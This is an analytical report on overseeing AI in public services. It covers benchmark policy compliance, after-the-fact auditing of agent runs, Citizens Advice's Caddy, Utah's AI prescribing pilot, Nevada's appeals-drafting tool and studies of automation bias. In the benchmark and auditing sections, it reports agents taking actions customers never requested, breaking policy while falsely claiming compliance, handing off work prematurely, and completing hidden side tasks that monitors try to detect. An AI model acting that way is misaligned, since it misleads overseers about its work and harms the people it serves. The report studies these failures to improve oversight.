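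Coded rules can also test decisions an agency has already made. California counties must explain each food benefit decision in a written notice. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system that compares the stated reasons with coded eligibility rules, using facts from published appeal decisions. An outsider could use this method without seeing how the county reached its decision, though appealed cases aren't typical of all decisions.

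### Why a correct proof can support a wrong answer

Translation errors often involve exceptions. An and colleagues worked through an airline's refund policy that first refuses refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then allows them for some of those people, including passengers denied boarding. The automatic translation treated the opening sentence as absolute, so the check returned "impossible" for a correct answer about denied boarding. After several hours of human correction, wrong approvals in 62 test cases fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. Only about a third of the tests were new to the people making the corrections, so these results may somewhat overstate the improvement.

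A solver enforces a badly written rule as strictly as a well-written one. Sterling acknowledges this in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* and excludes badly written rules from the supervising program's safety guarantee. One way to look for errors in translating a rule into logic is to translate the formula back into English, translate that English into logic again, and test whether the two formulas are equivalent. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett tried this on two Texas legal codes in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. A mismatch shows that at least one translation went wrong, but a match is weaker evidence that the translations are right, because an LLM can make the same mistake twice.

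Comparing coded rules with a second, independent encoding is a stronger test. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that family benefit rules written in Catala, a programming language for legislation, matched the official calculator and exposed a rule missing from an OpenFisca encoding. It also notes that earlier work had not tested coded rules against independent records of real outcomes across different versions of the law.

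When rules change, the code that checks answers against them can fall out of date. If the guidance team updates the housing page on 1 April and nobody updates the code, the solver will reject correct answers based on the new 18-hour limit and approve wrong ones based on the old 16-hour limit. The service is then worse than it would be with no check. The eligibility system in *Confidently Wrong* keeps every version of a rule permanently and records which version replaced it. For backdated claims, an agency also needs the dates when each version applied.

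Missing facts are easier to handle if the assistant can ask for them. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) introduces BeNYfits, a test in which an assistant must question a user, in as few turns as possible, to decide whether they qualify for public benefits. It should skip questions that no longer matter, such as those about other qualifying circumstances once someone qualifies for a training scheme as a former foster child. A wrong fact is harder to detect than a missing one. AWS's documentation gives the example of a student who says a fake doctor's note excuses late homework. If the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine, the check may mark the statement as valid.

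Words such as "reasonable" cause a different problem. Suppose an officer may waive the savings limit when it is reasonable to do so. A programmer could add a yes-or-no field called "reasonable", but an LLM would then have to fill it in, and the solver would use that judgement without checking it. The programmer could instead define "reasonable" as rent above half of income, but that would replace the officer's discretion with a rule nobody enacted. It would be safer for the engine to stop and send the case to an officer. This account is consistent with Nair and colleagues' finding that the solver added nothing on workplace conduct.

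The number of rules that need judgement varies with the policy. In the simulated flight-booking service of *PROBE* (2026), fixed code could check 16 of 20 rules, and an LLM judged the other four during training. One of those four was whether the user had explicitly confirmed a change, which takes judgement when the reply is ambiguous, such as "I suppose so".

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that even a valid statement can mislead, because people routinely infer more than it strictly implies. "You can't claim if you have more than 10,000 in savings" is true under the housing rules, but many readers with 5,000 would conclude that they can claim, whatever their hours. Chan and colleagues recommend using LLMs to look for such inferences, because LLMs interpret text much as people do.

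### Following a policy over a whole conversation

An assistant that acts for people has to follow rules across many steps. The best-known tests of this are the τ-bench (tau-bench) family, started at the AI company Sierra. An LLM plays a customer, and the assistant gets a written policy to follow and software for looking up and changing records. In the later τ²-bench, a run passes if the records end up in the right state and the assistant's messages meet specified requirements.

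*PolicyGuard* (2026) counts 24 airline tasks in which the assistant must refuse and 26 in which it must act. An assistant that refused everything could therefore score up to 48%. A single pass rate doesn't show whether an assistant is competent or merely cautious, so an agency should ask for a separate pass rate for each kind of task.

The newest version makes the policy harder to find. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built τ-Knowledge, whose banking tasks require the assistant to search a collection of internal documents. According to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* (2026), the collection has 698 documents, and an average task draws on about 19. In March 2026 the best model passed 25.5% of tasks on the first try, compared with more than 80% for leading models on the older tests. Giving models the right documents raised the best score only to about 40%, so search was only part of the problem. By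 May the best score was 37.4%, according to ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026). Many models took the correct actions and then added others that the customer hadn't requested, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card.

A pass doesn't prove that the assistant followed every rule. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) relabelled τ³-bench runs for policy compliance and found at least one violation in 123 of 164 runs by one model and 151 of 163 by another. The assistant's own report isn't much help either. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test with long policy documents, found that nearly every failed run ended with the assistant confidently stating that it had complied, often citing the sections it had broken.

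Some apparent failures come from unclear rules in the policy. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) examined 1,968 runs by three models and found 17 places where the written rules allowed more than one defensible reading. The benchmark's airline policy, for instance, forbids changes to basic economy flights but doesn't mention cancelling and rebooking. The models passed 37% of the airline tasks affected by these gaps and 51% of the other airline tasks. When the maintainers later revised the benchmark, they gave opposite answers to two tasks under the same unclear clause.

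The shop tasks had gaps too, but they did no harm because the ordering software enforced the rules with 32 built-in checks. The airline's booking software, by contrast, doesn't check who is eligible for a cancellation, according to the airline policy. Cao has only two services to compare, so can't separate the effect of simpler rules from that of stricter software. Still, a benefits office would be wise to have its payment system reject any claim that breaks the savings rule, whatever the assistant has concluded.

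Checks on single steps can miss violations that build up across steps. Sterling gives the example of two AI agents that share a budget of 100,000. One spends 45,000 and the other 60,000, so each payment is within the budget but the total exceeds it. For this reason, *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls for checks that follow the whole workflow.

A strict check can also leave rejected attempts out of the log. PolicyGuard's checker removes a blocked action from the saved conversation. PolicyGuard also tested an alternative that leaves a visible "policy violation" entry.

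An assistant can also fail by handing too much to people. *MANTRA* (2026) analysed 10,895 failed compliance checks and attributed 76% to missing steps, such as a lookup the assistant should have done first. In the τ²-bench tasks, the most common forbidden action was transferring the customer to a person too early, which happened 224 times. An agency won't notice these early transfers if it counts every referral as a safe outcome.

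### Checking finished runs against a new rule

An agency may need to check old conversations against a new rule, for example if it discovers a problem in June and wants to search everything its assistant did since January. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this without rereading every run for each new rule. An LLM reads each finished run once, without knowing which rules will matter, and writes a short factual account that they call a ledger. Unlike Dai and colleagues' ledger, which is an independent recording, this one is a summary. Another LLM later checks only the summary against each new rule.

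They used 900 runs: 300 from τ-bench, 300 from τ²-bench's telecom service, and 300 from SHADE-Arena, where half the AI agents had completed a hidden side task. They measured how often the checking model gave a higher suspicion score to a run that broke a rule than to one that didn't. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

On all eight sets of rules, the same small model did at least as well checking the summaries as checking the full runs, and on four it did significantly better with the summaries. On SHADE-Arena rules that combined several facts, such as "no email to an address the user didn't mention", it scored 0.777 with the summaries, while a larger model that reread the full runs scored 0.713. With false alarms held to about 10%, the small model caught 60% of violations of these rules and the larger model caught 45%. Both would miss too many violations to support a claim that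 none occurred.

Checking one SHADE-Arena run against eight rules took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process) with a summary of the run, and 240,000 when the run was reread for each rule. For a single rule, the summary method took slightly more tokens than reading the run directly, because writing the summary also uses tokens.

The summaries lost evidence in three situations. When agents operated a computer, the evidence was often deep in long files or command outputs, and summaries scored 0.770, compared with 0.896 for rereading. In the telecom runs, customers could change settings themselves, and summaries often left out whether the customer or the assistant had acted. Summaries also did worse on rules about the content of messages, such as whether an email revealed private information.

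That last weakness matters most for public information services. If the benefits office learns in June that its assistant kept quoting the 16-hour limit in April, it has to find every conversation with the wrong number. A summary might record only that the assistant "explained the eligibility rules". Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the original runs, because no later check can use a fact that the summary omits.

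## Caddy and the supervisor who approves each answer

Software that checks answers against coded rules still has to refer some cases to a person. Caddy, an AI assistant for charity advisers in England and Wales, was built to refer all of them. Its users work for Citizens Advice, a network of local charities that gives the public free advice on benefits, debt, housing and other problems. When an adviser asks Caddy a question, a supervisor has to approve the draft answer before the adviser sees it. Clients never deal with Caddy directly.

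The Citizens Advice group for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford, in Greater Manchester, developed Caddy with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government team that builds AI tools for public services. UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, reported that the partners would start at two centres and then publish the code for others. Stuart Pearson, of the Manchester group, later answered questions about Caddy at an event run by the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations (SCVO). According to SCVO's *Building Caddy*, the first prototype took about four weeks and the sturdier version about a year, partly because people worked on it only around two days a week.

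### From the adviser's question to the client

The woman in the housing supplement example might phone Citizens Advice instead of asking a government website. An adviser would type her question into Caddy, which runs inside the office's existing chat software. Caddy searches GOV.UK and the charity's own guidance for advisers, and an LLM (Claude in March 2025) drafts an answer with links.

Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, a write-up of a talk by Pearson, describes how the supervisor then reads the draft, types any edits or extra context in a box, and presses thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the adviser receives the answer with the supervisor's additions and explains it to the client in their own words. According to i.AI's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments after a thumbs down.

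Hiding the draft until a supervisor approves it is a sensible precaution, because an adviser with a client on the phone might otherwise read out a confidently worded but wrong answer before the supervisor corrected it.

Before Caddy, trainees sent difficult questions to supervisors, who worked out the answers themselves. Checking a draft is quicker, but automation bias may keep a supervisor from noticing that a fluent draft leaves out the savings limit. The supervisor may also see only what the adviser typed. If the client mentioned 12,000 in savings and the adviser left it out, even a careful supervisor could approve an answer that is wrong for the client.

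Approval also matters for regulation. Organisations that give immigration advice need accreditation, and Pearson told the SCVO audience that Caddy fits the requirements because it doesn't give advice itself. A supervisor in an accredited organisation validates every response. That argument holds only if supervisors actually review every response.

### The randomised trial

i.AI tested Caddy in a randomised controlled trial, in which some advisers had the tool and a control group did not. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that the results came from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy, after a first rollout to six local offices. Stanford Law School describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six offices, which appears to be the same exercise.

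| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Drafts good enough to pass to advisers without revision | 80% |
| Time to draft, review and return an answer | Usually within 4 minutes |
| Advisers who said they were confident in their advice | More than twice as likely as the control group |
| Advisers who said they could resolve the client's problem | 1.5 times as likely as the control group |

A randomised trial was a good choice. Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), written for the UK government, tells evaluators to consider an experiment first. Random assignment guards against the possibility that the advisers who chose to use Caddy were keener or more experienced.

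But the published summaries don't report how many advisers took part, how i.AI assigned them, or how the control group got its answers. If 20 advisers handled all 1,000 calls, the trial would be much weaker evidence about confidence than the number of calls suggests, because it would have measured the confidence of only 20 people. "Twice as likely" is also hard to interpret without the starting rate, since it could mean a rise from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%.

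The time saving is uncertain too. Stanford Law School reports that response times fell by 50%, from ten minutes to four, but that is a fall of 60%. A Sky News story carried by More Radio reports that the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four. The four minutes is the wait for an answer in the first account and the length of the whole call in the second.

i.AI has been frank about how hard these trials are to run. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025), a post by its impact and evaluation lead, mentions people in control groups who borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tool under test. The post doesn't link this to Caddy. If it did happen there, Caddy's real effect on advisers would probably be larger than the trial found. The post suggests randomising whole teams to keep the groups apart.

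The claim about resolving problems has become stronger in retelling. UKAuthority reported that advisers *said* they could resolve the client's problem. i.AI's own summary, *Caddy*, omits that this was the advisers' own judgment and describes them as 1.5 times more likely to resolve the problem. Nobody appears to have checked with the clients, who might have learned weeks later that a claim had failed.

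The trial also couldn't show what the supervisors contributed, because it tested Caddy and the supervisor together. i.AI could have separated the two by having experts mark the drafts before and after review. The published results don't cover supervisors' workload either, although reducing it was one of the project's aims.

### What the 80% figure measures

The 80% is an approval rate, but Stanford Law School treats it as Caddy's accuracy rate. The approval rate can be lower than the accuracy rate, because a supervisor may add a useful detail to a draft that was already correct, or higher, because a supervisor may approve a draft that is wrong. If supervisors approved every draft without reading it, the approval rate would rise to 100%, but the answers would be no more accurate.

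To estimate how often approved answers are still wrong, someone other than the approving supervisor would have to check a sample of them against the guidance. A bigger trial without that check wouldn't provide the estimate.

i.AI has done something like this for another project. According to its page *Building better frontline services*, experts reviewed 277 cases from Medguard, a study of whether AI could spot unsafe prescriptions in health service records. The AI detected every known prescribing problem, which sounds excellent. But it identified all the relevant issues and also recommended the right action in only 46.9% of cases, mainly because it reasoned poorly about the patient's circumstances. A similar review of Caddy could separate answers that found the right rule from answers that applied it correctly to the client.

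### What the loop records and what rejected drafts can teach

Each pass through the loop produces a question, a draft with links, a verdict and sometimes a comment. i.AI must have kept the verdicts for the trial, or it couldn't have calculated the 80%. Pearson described a narrower everyday record. He told the SCVO audience that a dashboard tracks advisers' questions and the subjects they cover, so that managers can see gaps in each adviser's knowledge. The dashboard could help with training, but advisers who know about it may hesitate to ask basic questions.

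The rejected drafts are more useful for improving Caddy itself. Pearson's team traced failures in the pilot to vague questions and to Caddy's restriction to two websites, which didn't cover some specialised benefit and debt cases. The table gives invented examples of how a supervisor's comment could lead to a fix.

| Supervisor's comment | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Neither site covers zero-hours contracts" | Missing source | Add a trusted source |
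| "Depends on her savings" | Vague question | Have Caddy ask about savings before it drafts |
| "The limit has been 18 hours since 1 April" | Old page in the index | Update the index and ask the question again |
| "The page says the opposite" | Model misread the passage | Change the instructions or model, and keep the question as a test |

A comment such as "Wrong limit" is little use unless the system also keeps the draft and the retrieved passages. A thumbs down with no comment is even less informative.

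Rejected drafts also show only the errors that supervisors notice. If supervisors don't know about a rule change, they will approve drafts that break the new rule. A team that learned only from rejections would end up with a tool that makes the mistakes its supervisors miss, so the team should re-mark some approved drafts as well.

The approval record ends with the answer on the adviser's screen. Advisers rephrase that answer for the client and can leave out a condition. If the client later complains about bad advice, the approved text shows what the adviser saw, but only a recording or a good case note would show what the adviser told her.

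### Debt advice letters at the Money Advice Trust

A letter leaves better evidence. The Money Advice Trust, the charity that runs the helpline National Debtline, has tested using AI to draft letters from call transcripts and client records. The letters confirm what an adviser told a client and what the client should do next. *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* (Joseph, 2026) reports results from two pilots that produced more than 500 letters. Over 45% were ready to send unchanged, and another 47% needed only minimal edits, which took less than two or three minutes. The remaining letters, up to 8% or about 40 in 500, needed more work.

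Caddy's 80% isn't comparable with the 45%, partly because a letter covers a whole conversation and contains many more details that a reviewer might want to change. Caddy's figure would presumably have been higher too if supervisors had counted lightly edited drafts as passes. The reviews also differ because an adviser who spoke to the client can compare the letter with what they remember, whereas Caddy's supervisor was not on the call.

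Editing time is a poor guide to how serious the errors were. Changing a monthly payment from £84 to £48 takes a few seconds, but sending the wrong figure could leave someone short of money for food. The trust could learn more by separating style edits from factual corrections. Joseph, its director of strategy, concludes that staff must always review the letters, because the model can introduce inaccuracies or assumptions.

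### Caddy in 2026

By 2026 Caddy was live in more than 40 local Citizens Advice offices, with more than 70 others on a waiting list, according to *Building better frontline services*. The aim is to reach all 250 offices in England and Wales. The page also gives a 90% approval rating, which reflects advisers' opinions of the tool, not the share of drafts that supervisors approve.

According to the same page, Caddy sends answers for human checks "when needed", but i.AI's earlier summary stated that advisers and supervisors *always* review them. The difference may come from loose wording or a change in the rule. The page doesn't explain who decides when a check is needed. Without a written rule, an auditor who found an answer with no approval couldn't tell whether someone had skipped the review or Caddy had correctly released it.

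A change would fit the plans Pearson described in 2025. Some advisers didn't want to wait for a supervisor in low-risk cases, so the team was considering letting experienced advisers approve answers themselves. It also hoped to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers for use without review, and perhaps later a chatbot for clients. Like any pre-approved answers, those in the bank would need rechecking whenever the guidance changed.

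### When a sample can replace full review

Full review is expensive, so a service with a good record will eventually want to reduce it. Setting the conditions in advance is better than letting review fade as supervisors get busier. An AI prescribing pilot that started in Utah in October 2026 has a schedule for reducing review. In the pilot, Nolla Health, a private company, uses AI to prescribe acne treatments to adults. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how a rule applies to a specific AI product for a limited, supervised period.

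ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out three stages:

| Stage | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 patients | The AI issues prescriptions directly; a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
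| Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect | Not given |

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as the *next* 500 or so patients, so it would end nearer to 600 patients. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. It also sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes.

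Even with these conditions, 100 patients can't establish much. If physicians agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. If none of the 100 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be almost 3%. That uncertainty may be acceptable for acne creams, since the AI can't prescribe anything stronger than treatments applied to the skin. Utah set a stricter test for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in advance and agree with more than 98%, which allows at most four disagreements.

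Caddy's 80% would fail either test. But supervisors may have revised some drafts only to make them clearer, so Citizens Advice would first need to record which changes corrected an error. It should also measure agreement separately for each subject. If supervisors agreed with 98% of 900 answers on energy bills and 70% of 100 answers on immigration, the overall rate would be just over 95%, so the immigration answers would pass with the rest.

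Approving each answer before it is sent can stop an error from reaching anyone, while reviewing a sample afterwards mostly helps a service estimate how often errors happen. If an advice service gives 1,000 answers a month and ten are wrong, a random 10% sample would contain one of the ten on average, and none in about one month in three.

Utah's extra review of side effects wouldn't transfer well to benefits advice, because a client wrongly told that she can't claim may never find out, whereas a patient will probably notice a bad skin reaction. An advice service could make up for this by continuing to review every answer that tells someone they don't qualify.

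Someone also has to remain responsible when people review less of the AI's work. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's 12-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's terms of service can't exclude its legal liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. The agreement also lets the company share data with state-vetted outside auditors, so whether physicians agree with the AI need not be the only evidence.

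The reported conditions cover when a service can move from approving every answer to checking a sample, but not when it should move back, and benefits advice would need both. If the hours limit changes on 1 April, a high rate of agreement in March is little evidence that the assistant will apply the new limit. A service that already checks only a sample should return to approving every answer on that subject until the assistant has established a high rate of agreement under the new limit.

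## Nevada's unemployment appeals and the limits of human sign-off

Having a person approve every answer protects the public only if that person notices the wrong ones. Nevada depends on that person's review in its unemployment appeals, where a Google-run AI tool drafts the ruling and a state employee, called an appeals referee, has to sign it. The referees sign administrative decisions that can give an unemployed person thousands of dollars or take the money away, whereas Caddy's supervisors approve advice.

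### From the hearing to a signed ruling

The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) runs the state's unemployment insurance. When someone appeals a benefit decision, a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence and testimony from all sides, and issues a written decision within 30 days. After the pandemic, DETR had a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals. It began working with Google in 2023, and state officials approved a contract in August 2024.

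Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes how the tool drafts a ruling from the hearing transcript, the case documents, and passages it retrieves from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals. The draft approves, denies or modifies the claim. A referee signs the draft or, if they disagree with it, revises it, and DETR then investigates the discrepancy. DETR also planned a committee to look for bias and invented content, which would meet weekly while Google's model was being tuned and quarterly after launch.

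Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. The referee's signature therefore carries unusual weight. If the referee signs a draft that says a claimant resigned when she was laid off, the court may have to accept that she resigned. A mistake about the law should be easier to correct on appeal.

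The tool can be used without claimants' consent. State Senator Dina Neal called this "backwards" in *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (The Nevada Independent, March 2026), the fullest account of the project.

### The 90% requirement and the faults found in testing

The contract requires a 90% success rate, measured by how often state workers judge the tool's decision correct. DETR wants the true rate to be a bit higher. The rate applies to drafts before a referee corrects them, so a tool that barely met the requirement would produce 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000.

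It also measures agreement with state workers, and so depends on how carefully they look. DETR tested the tool on old appeals, which have an outcome on file to compare with the draft. But the original referee may have got the case wrong, and the tool may reach the right outcome for a bad reason. As with the airline tests, a single success rate can also hide a bias towards refusal. Separate error rates for drafts that wrongly deny benefits and drafts that wrongly grant them would be more informative.

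In testing, DETR found that the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and that it didn't gather information from all the documents in an appeal. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, told The Nevada Independent that the developers had fixed both problems, but that teaching the tool to rule accurately "is taking a lot longer than we thought."

A referee can catch the first fault by looking up the law the draft cites. The second is harder to catch because nothing in the draft points to it. If the tool skips a doctor's note, the ruling may still read well, and the referee has to remember the note or go back through the file to notice the omission.

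In 2024 DETR expected to launch the tool within several months. By March 2026 it had spent about $1.1 million of a planned $2.6 million and still wasn't using it. DETR deserves some credit for the delay, because it held back a tool that wasn't accurate enough. It also dropped a separate AI invoice project that fell short of expectations.

### An award entry for a tool that was not yet in use

In 2025 DETR entered the project for an award from the National Association of State Chief Information Officers. In its entry, *Transforming Public Service*, DETR listed decision turnaround time as "Reduced by up to 75%" and said that claimants were getting benefits sooner. That May, Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) also described the tool as already in use. Carl Stanfield, DETR's chief information officer, said that work that used to take a referee hours "now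 takes five minutes". The state estimated that approvals had become four times faster, which is equivalent to a 75% cut in time.

Yet in March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that DETR planned to start using the tool "in the coming weeks". Both accounts could be true if the 75% came from tests on old appeals, and the entry does call its results "early". But a test on a closed appeal doesn't get anyone their benefits sooner. "Up to" also means that 75% was the best result, and the entry gives no average.

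Other claims in the entry are no better supported. It cites "external validation from the Department of Justice" on timeliness, although the federal Department of Labor sets the timeliness standards for unemployment appeals. It reports that consistency has "significantly improved" but gives no measurement.

The shrinking backlog isn't evidence that the tool works either. Outstanding appeals had already fallen to a little over 10,000 by the summer of 2024, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. Soon after the contract was in place, Sewell said the number was below 5,000. Referees must have cleared most of the backlog without the tool.

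*Lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (Lyle, September 2026) reports that DETR has since started using the tool. Neal said there had been no review of cases where the system failed or where automation bias may have played a part. A legislative committee has approved a proposal for a bill on government use of AI, which lawmakers will take up in the session starting in February 2027. The committee's chair, Senator Edgar Flores, said lawmakers had heard of people who were denied benefits and couldn't reach a person during the appeals process. Lyle doesn't link those complaints to this tool. Without a review, the 90% figure in the contract remains the best public guide to how accurate the drafts are.

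### Which appeals take less time

According to DETR's figures from March 2026, the tool takes about five minutes to draft a ruling and human review adds 10 to 30 minutes, for a rough total of 15 to 35 minutes. Without AI, the same work takes from ten minutes to several hours.

| Ruling written by hand | Drafted by the tool and reviewed | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15–35 minutes | 5–25 minutes longer |
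| 35 minutes | 15–35 minutes | Up to 20 minutes shorter |
| 1 hour | 15–35 minutes | 25–45 minutes shorter |
| 3 hours (DETR's average in 2024) | 15–35 minutes | 145–165 minutes shorter |
| 8 hours | 15–35 minutes | 445–465 minutes shorter |

The tool saves no time on the simplest appeals. A referee can do other work during the five minutes it takes to draft, so that wait may not matter much, but even a ten-minute review takes as long as writing a ten-minute ruling. For a three-hour ruling, the tool saves over 80% of the time, so DETR's claim of "up to 75%" is arithmetically plausible.

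The longest cases offer the largest time savings but are also the hardest to check in 30 minutes. Stanfield told Route Fifty that a hearing can last five hours. At ordinary speaking speed, that produces a transcript of around 40,000 words, which takes nearly three hours to read. A referee who reread all of it would still save time on a ruling that used to take a whole day, but far less than the table suggests. Otherwise, the referee would be relying on memory for whatever the draft left out.

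Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services argued in Gizmodo that the time savings only happen "if the review is very cursory". That seems too strong for a typical three-hour case, where half an hour of careful checking would still save a lot of time. It seems about right for short cases. For very long ones, whether it holds depends on how much of the record the referee needs to see again.

DETR's estimate of how long the review takes has grown. In May 2025, Stanfield estimated three to five minutes for "checking and validating for errors". Ten months later, a spokesperson said 10 to 30 minutes. The longer estimate is more reassuring about the quality of the review but makes the tool look less efficient.

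Claimants may notice less change than referees do. If a decision waits two weeks in a queue and then takes three hours to write, cutting the writing time to 30 minutes barely shortens the wait unless the queue also moves faster. A faster queue would have helped a great deal when 40,000 appeals were waiting, but it helps less now.

### How many wrong rulings get signed

The residual error after review depends on two quantities. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong and *d* the share of those that the referee catches and corrects. Then:

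residual error = e(1 − d)

If 10% of drafts are wrong and referees catch half of the wrong ones, 5% of signed rulings are wrong. The table gives the number per 1,000 appeals.

| Share of wrong drafts caught (d) | Wrong rulings if 10% of drafts are wrong | Wrong rulings if 5% of drafts are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 50 |
| 37% | 63 | 32 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 5 |

Nobody has published *d* for Nevada. The 37% comes from readers in Dai and colleagues' study, who were looking for altered records of coding work, so it only illustrates how low *d* can be when people check plausible text. Nevada's referees know their subject and were at the hearing, so they would presumably do better.

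The formula leaves out the harm that a reviewer can do. A referee may misremember the testimony and change a ruling that was right. If *s* is the share of correct drafts that referees spoil, the full sum is:

residual error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)s

Suppose again that 10% of drafts are wrong and referees catch half of them, but that referees also introduce errors into 2% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 appeals, 50 wrong drafts get through and 18 correct ones become wrong, for a total of 68 errors. Review still helps, because there would be 100 errors without it.

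Now suppose the tool improves until only 2% of its drafts are wrong, while the referees stay the same. Out of 1,000 drafts, they let 10 wrong ones through and spoil about 20 good ones, making roughly 30 errors, compared with 20 if nobody had reviewed the drafts. Review reduces errors only when referees correct more wrong drafts than they spoil good ones, which happens when ed is larger than (1 − e)s. This is no reason to remove the referee, since the law may require a person to decide and a claimant is entitled to a hearing in front of someone. But an agency can't assume that a second look always helps, especially once the drafts are good.

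Referees also make mistakes when they write rulings alone, so the error rate with the tool should be compared with the rate without it. Amy Perez, who worked on unemployment modernisation in Colorado and at the Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that states should deploy such tools only if they are "as good as or better than a human." The 6.8% error rate in the first example would be an improvement if unaided referees got 8% of appeals wrong, but not if they got 5% wrong. DETR could estimate the unaided rate by having a panel decide a sample of old appeals without seeing the original rulings.

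### Experiments on people who review an AI's advice

Researchers studied automation bias long before LLMs. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises two older reviews. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed over-reliance to how people direct their limited attention. Goddard and colleagues reached similar conclusions about medical decision support in 2012. LLMs may worsen the bias, because a fluent explanation makes an answer more believable.

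*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake people make with automated aids. They follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem the aid didn't flag (an error of omission). Nevada's tests turned up opportunities for both. A referee could make an error of commission by signing a ruling that applies the wrong law, or an error of omission by not noticing that the tool skipped a document.

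Ben Green's 2022 review, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, applied this research to governments. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He also argued that a promise of oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. He proposed instead requiring agencies to produce evidence that the planned oversight works before they adopt a system. Nevada promised a referee's review but, as far as the public record shows, had not measured how many errors such a review catches.

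The experimental evidence for Green's conclusion is mixed. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands, with 605 participants in the first, 904 in the second and 1,345 civil servants in the third. They found that people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, people were more inclined to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants didn't show that pattern, possibly because a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits had just made them wary.

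That result means that a machine's advice was no more persuasive than an expert's, which gives the agency only limited reassurance. A referee who trusted the tool as much as an experienced colleague could still sign many wrong drafts.

#### The European Commission's study

Researchers at the European Commission ran a large test of whether human overseers can stop an AI from discriminating. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a case study of human oversight in lending and hiring. A conference paper on the same work, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), describes the design in detail.

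First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a proxy for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers trained statistical models on the results, so the AI's advice was a real prediction. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

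Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. The professionals' payment depended on how an applicant they chose had actually performed. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected the grade.

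The warning didn't change how often people took the AI's advice. According to a summary by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, overseers followed it in 55% of cases whether or not the AI was biased. Their oversight didn't stop the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because overseers overrode it to suit their own preferences. Germans tended to favour German applicants, and Italians tended to favour Italian ones.

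Overseers ignored good and bad advice from the AI about equally, which is worrying, but they did not blindly obey it. With two applicants to choose from, someone who tossed a coin would agree with the AI about half the time. In an earlier summary, EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the study, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

A referee who couldn't tell wrong drafts from right ones would do worse by reversing some than by signing them all. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts were wrong and the referee reversed 10% of all drafts at random. On average, the referee would correct 10 wrong drafts and reverse 90 right ones, leaving 180 wrong rulings instead of 100.

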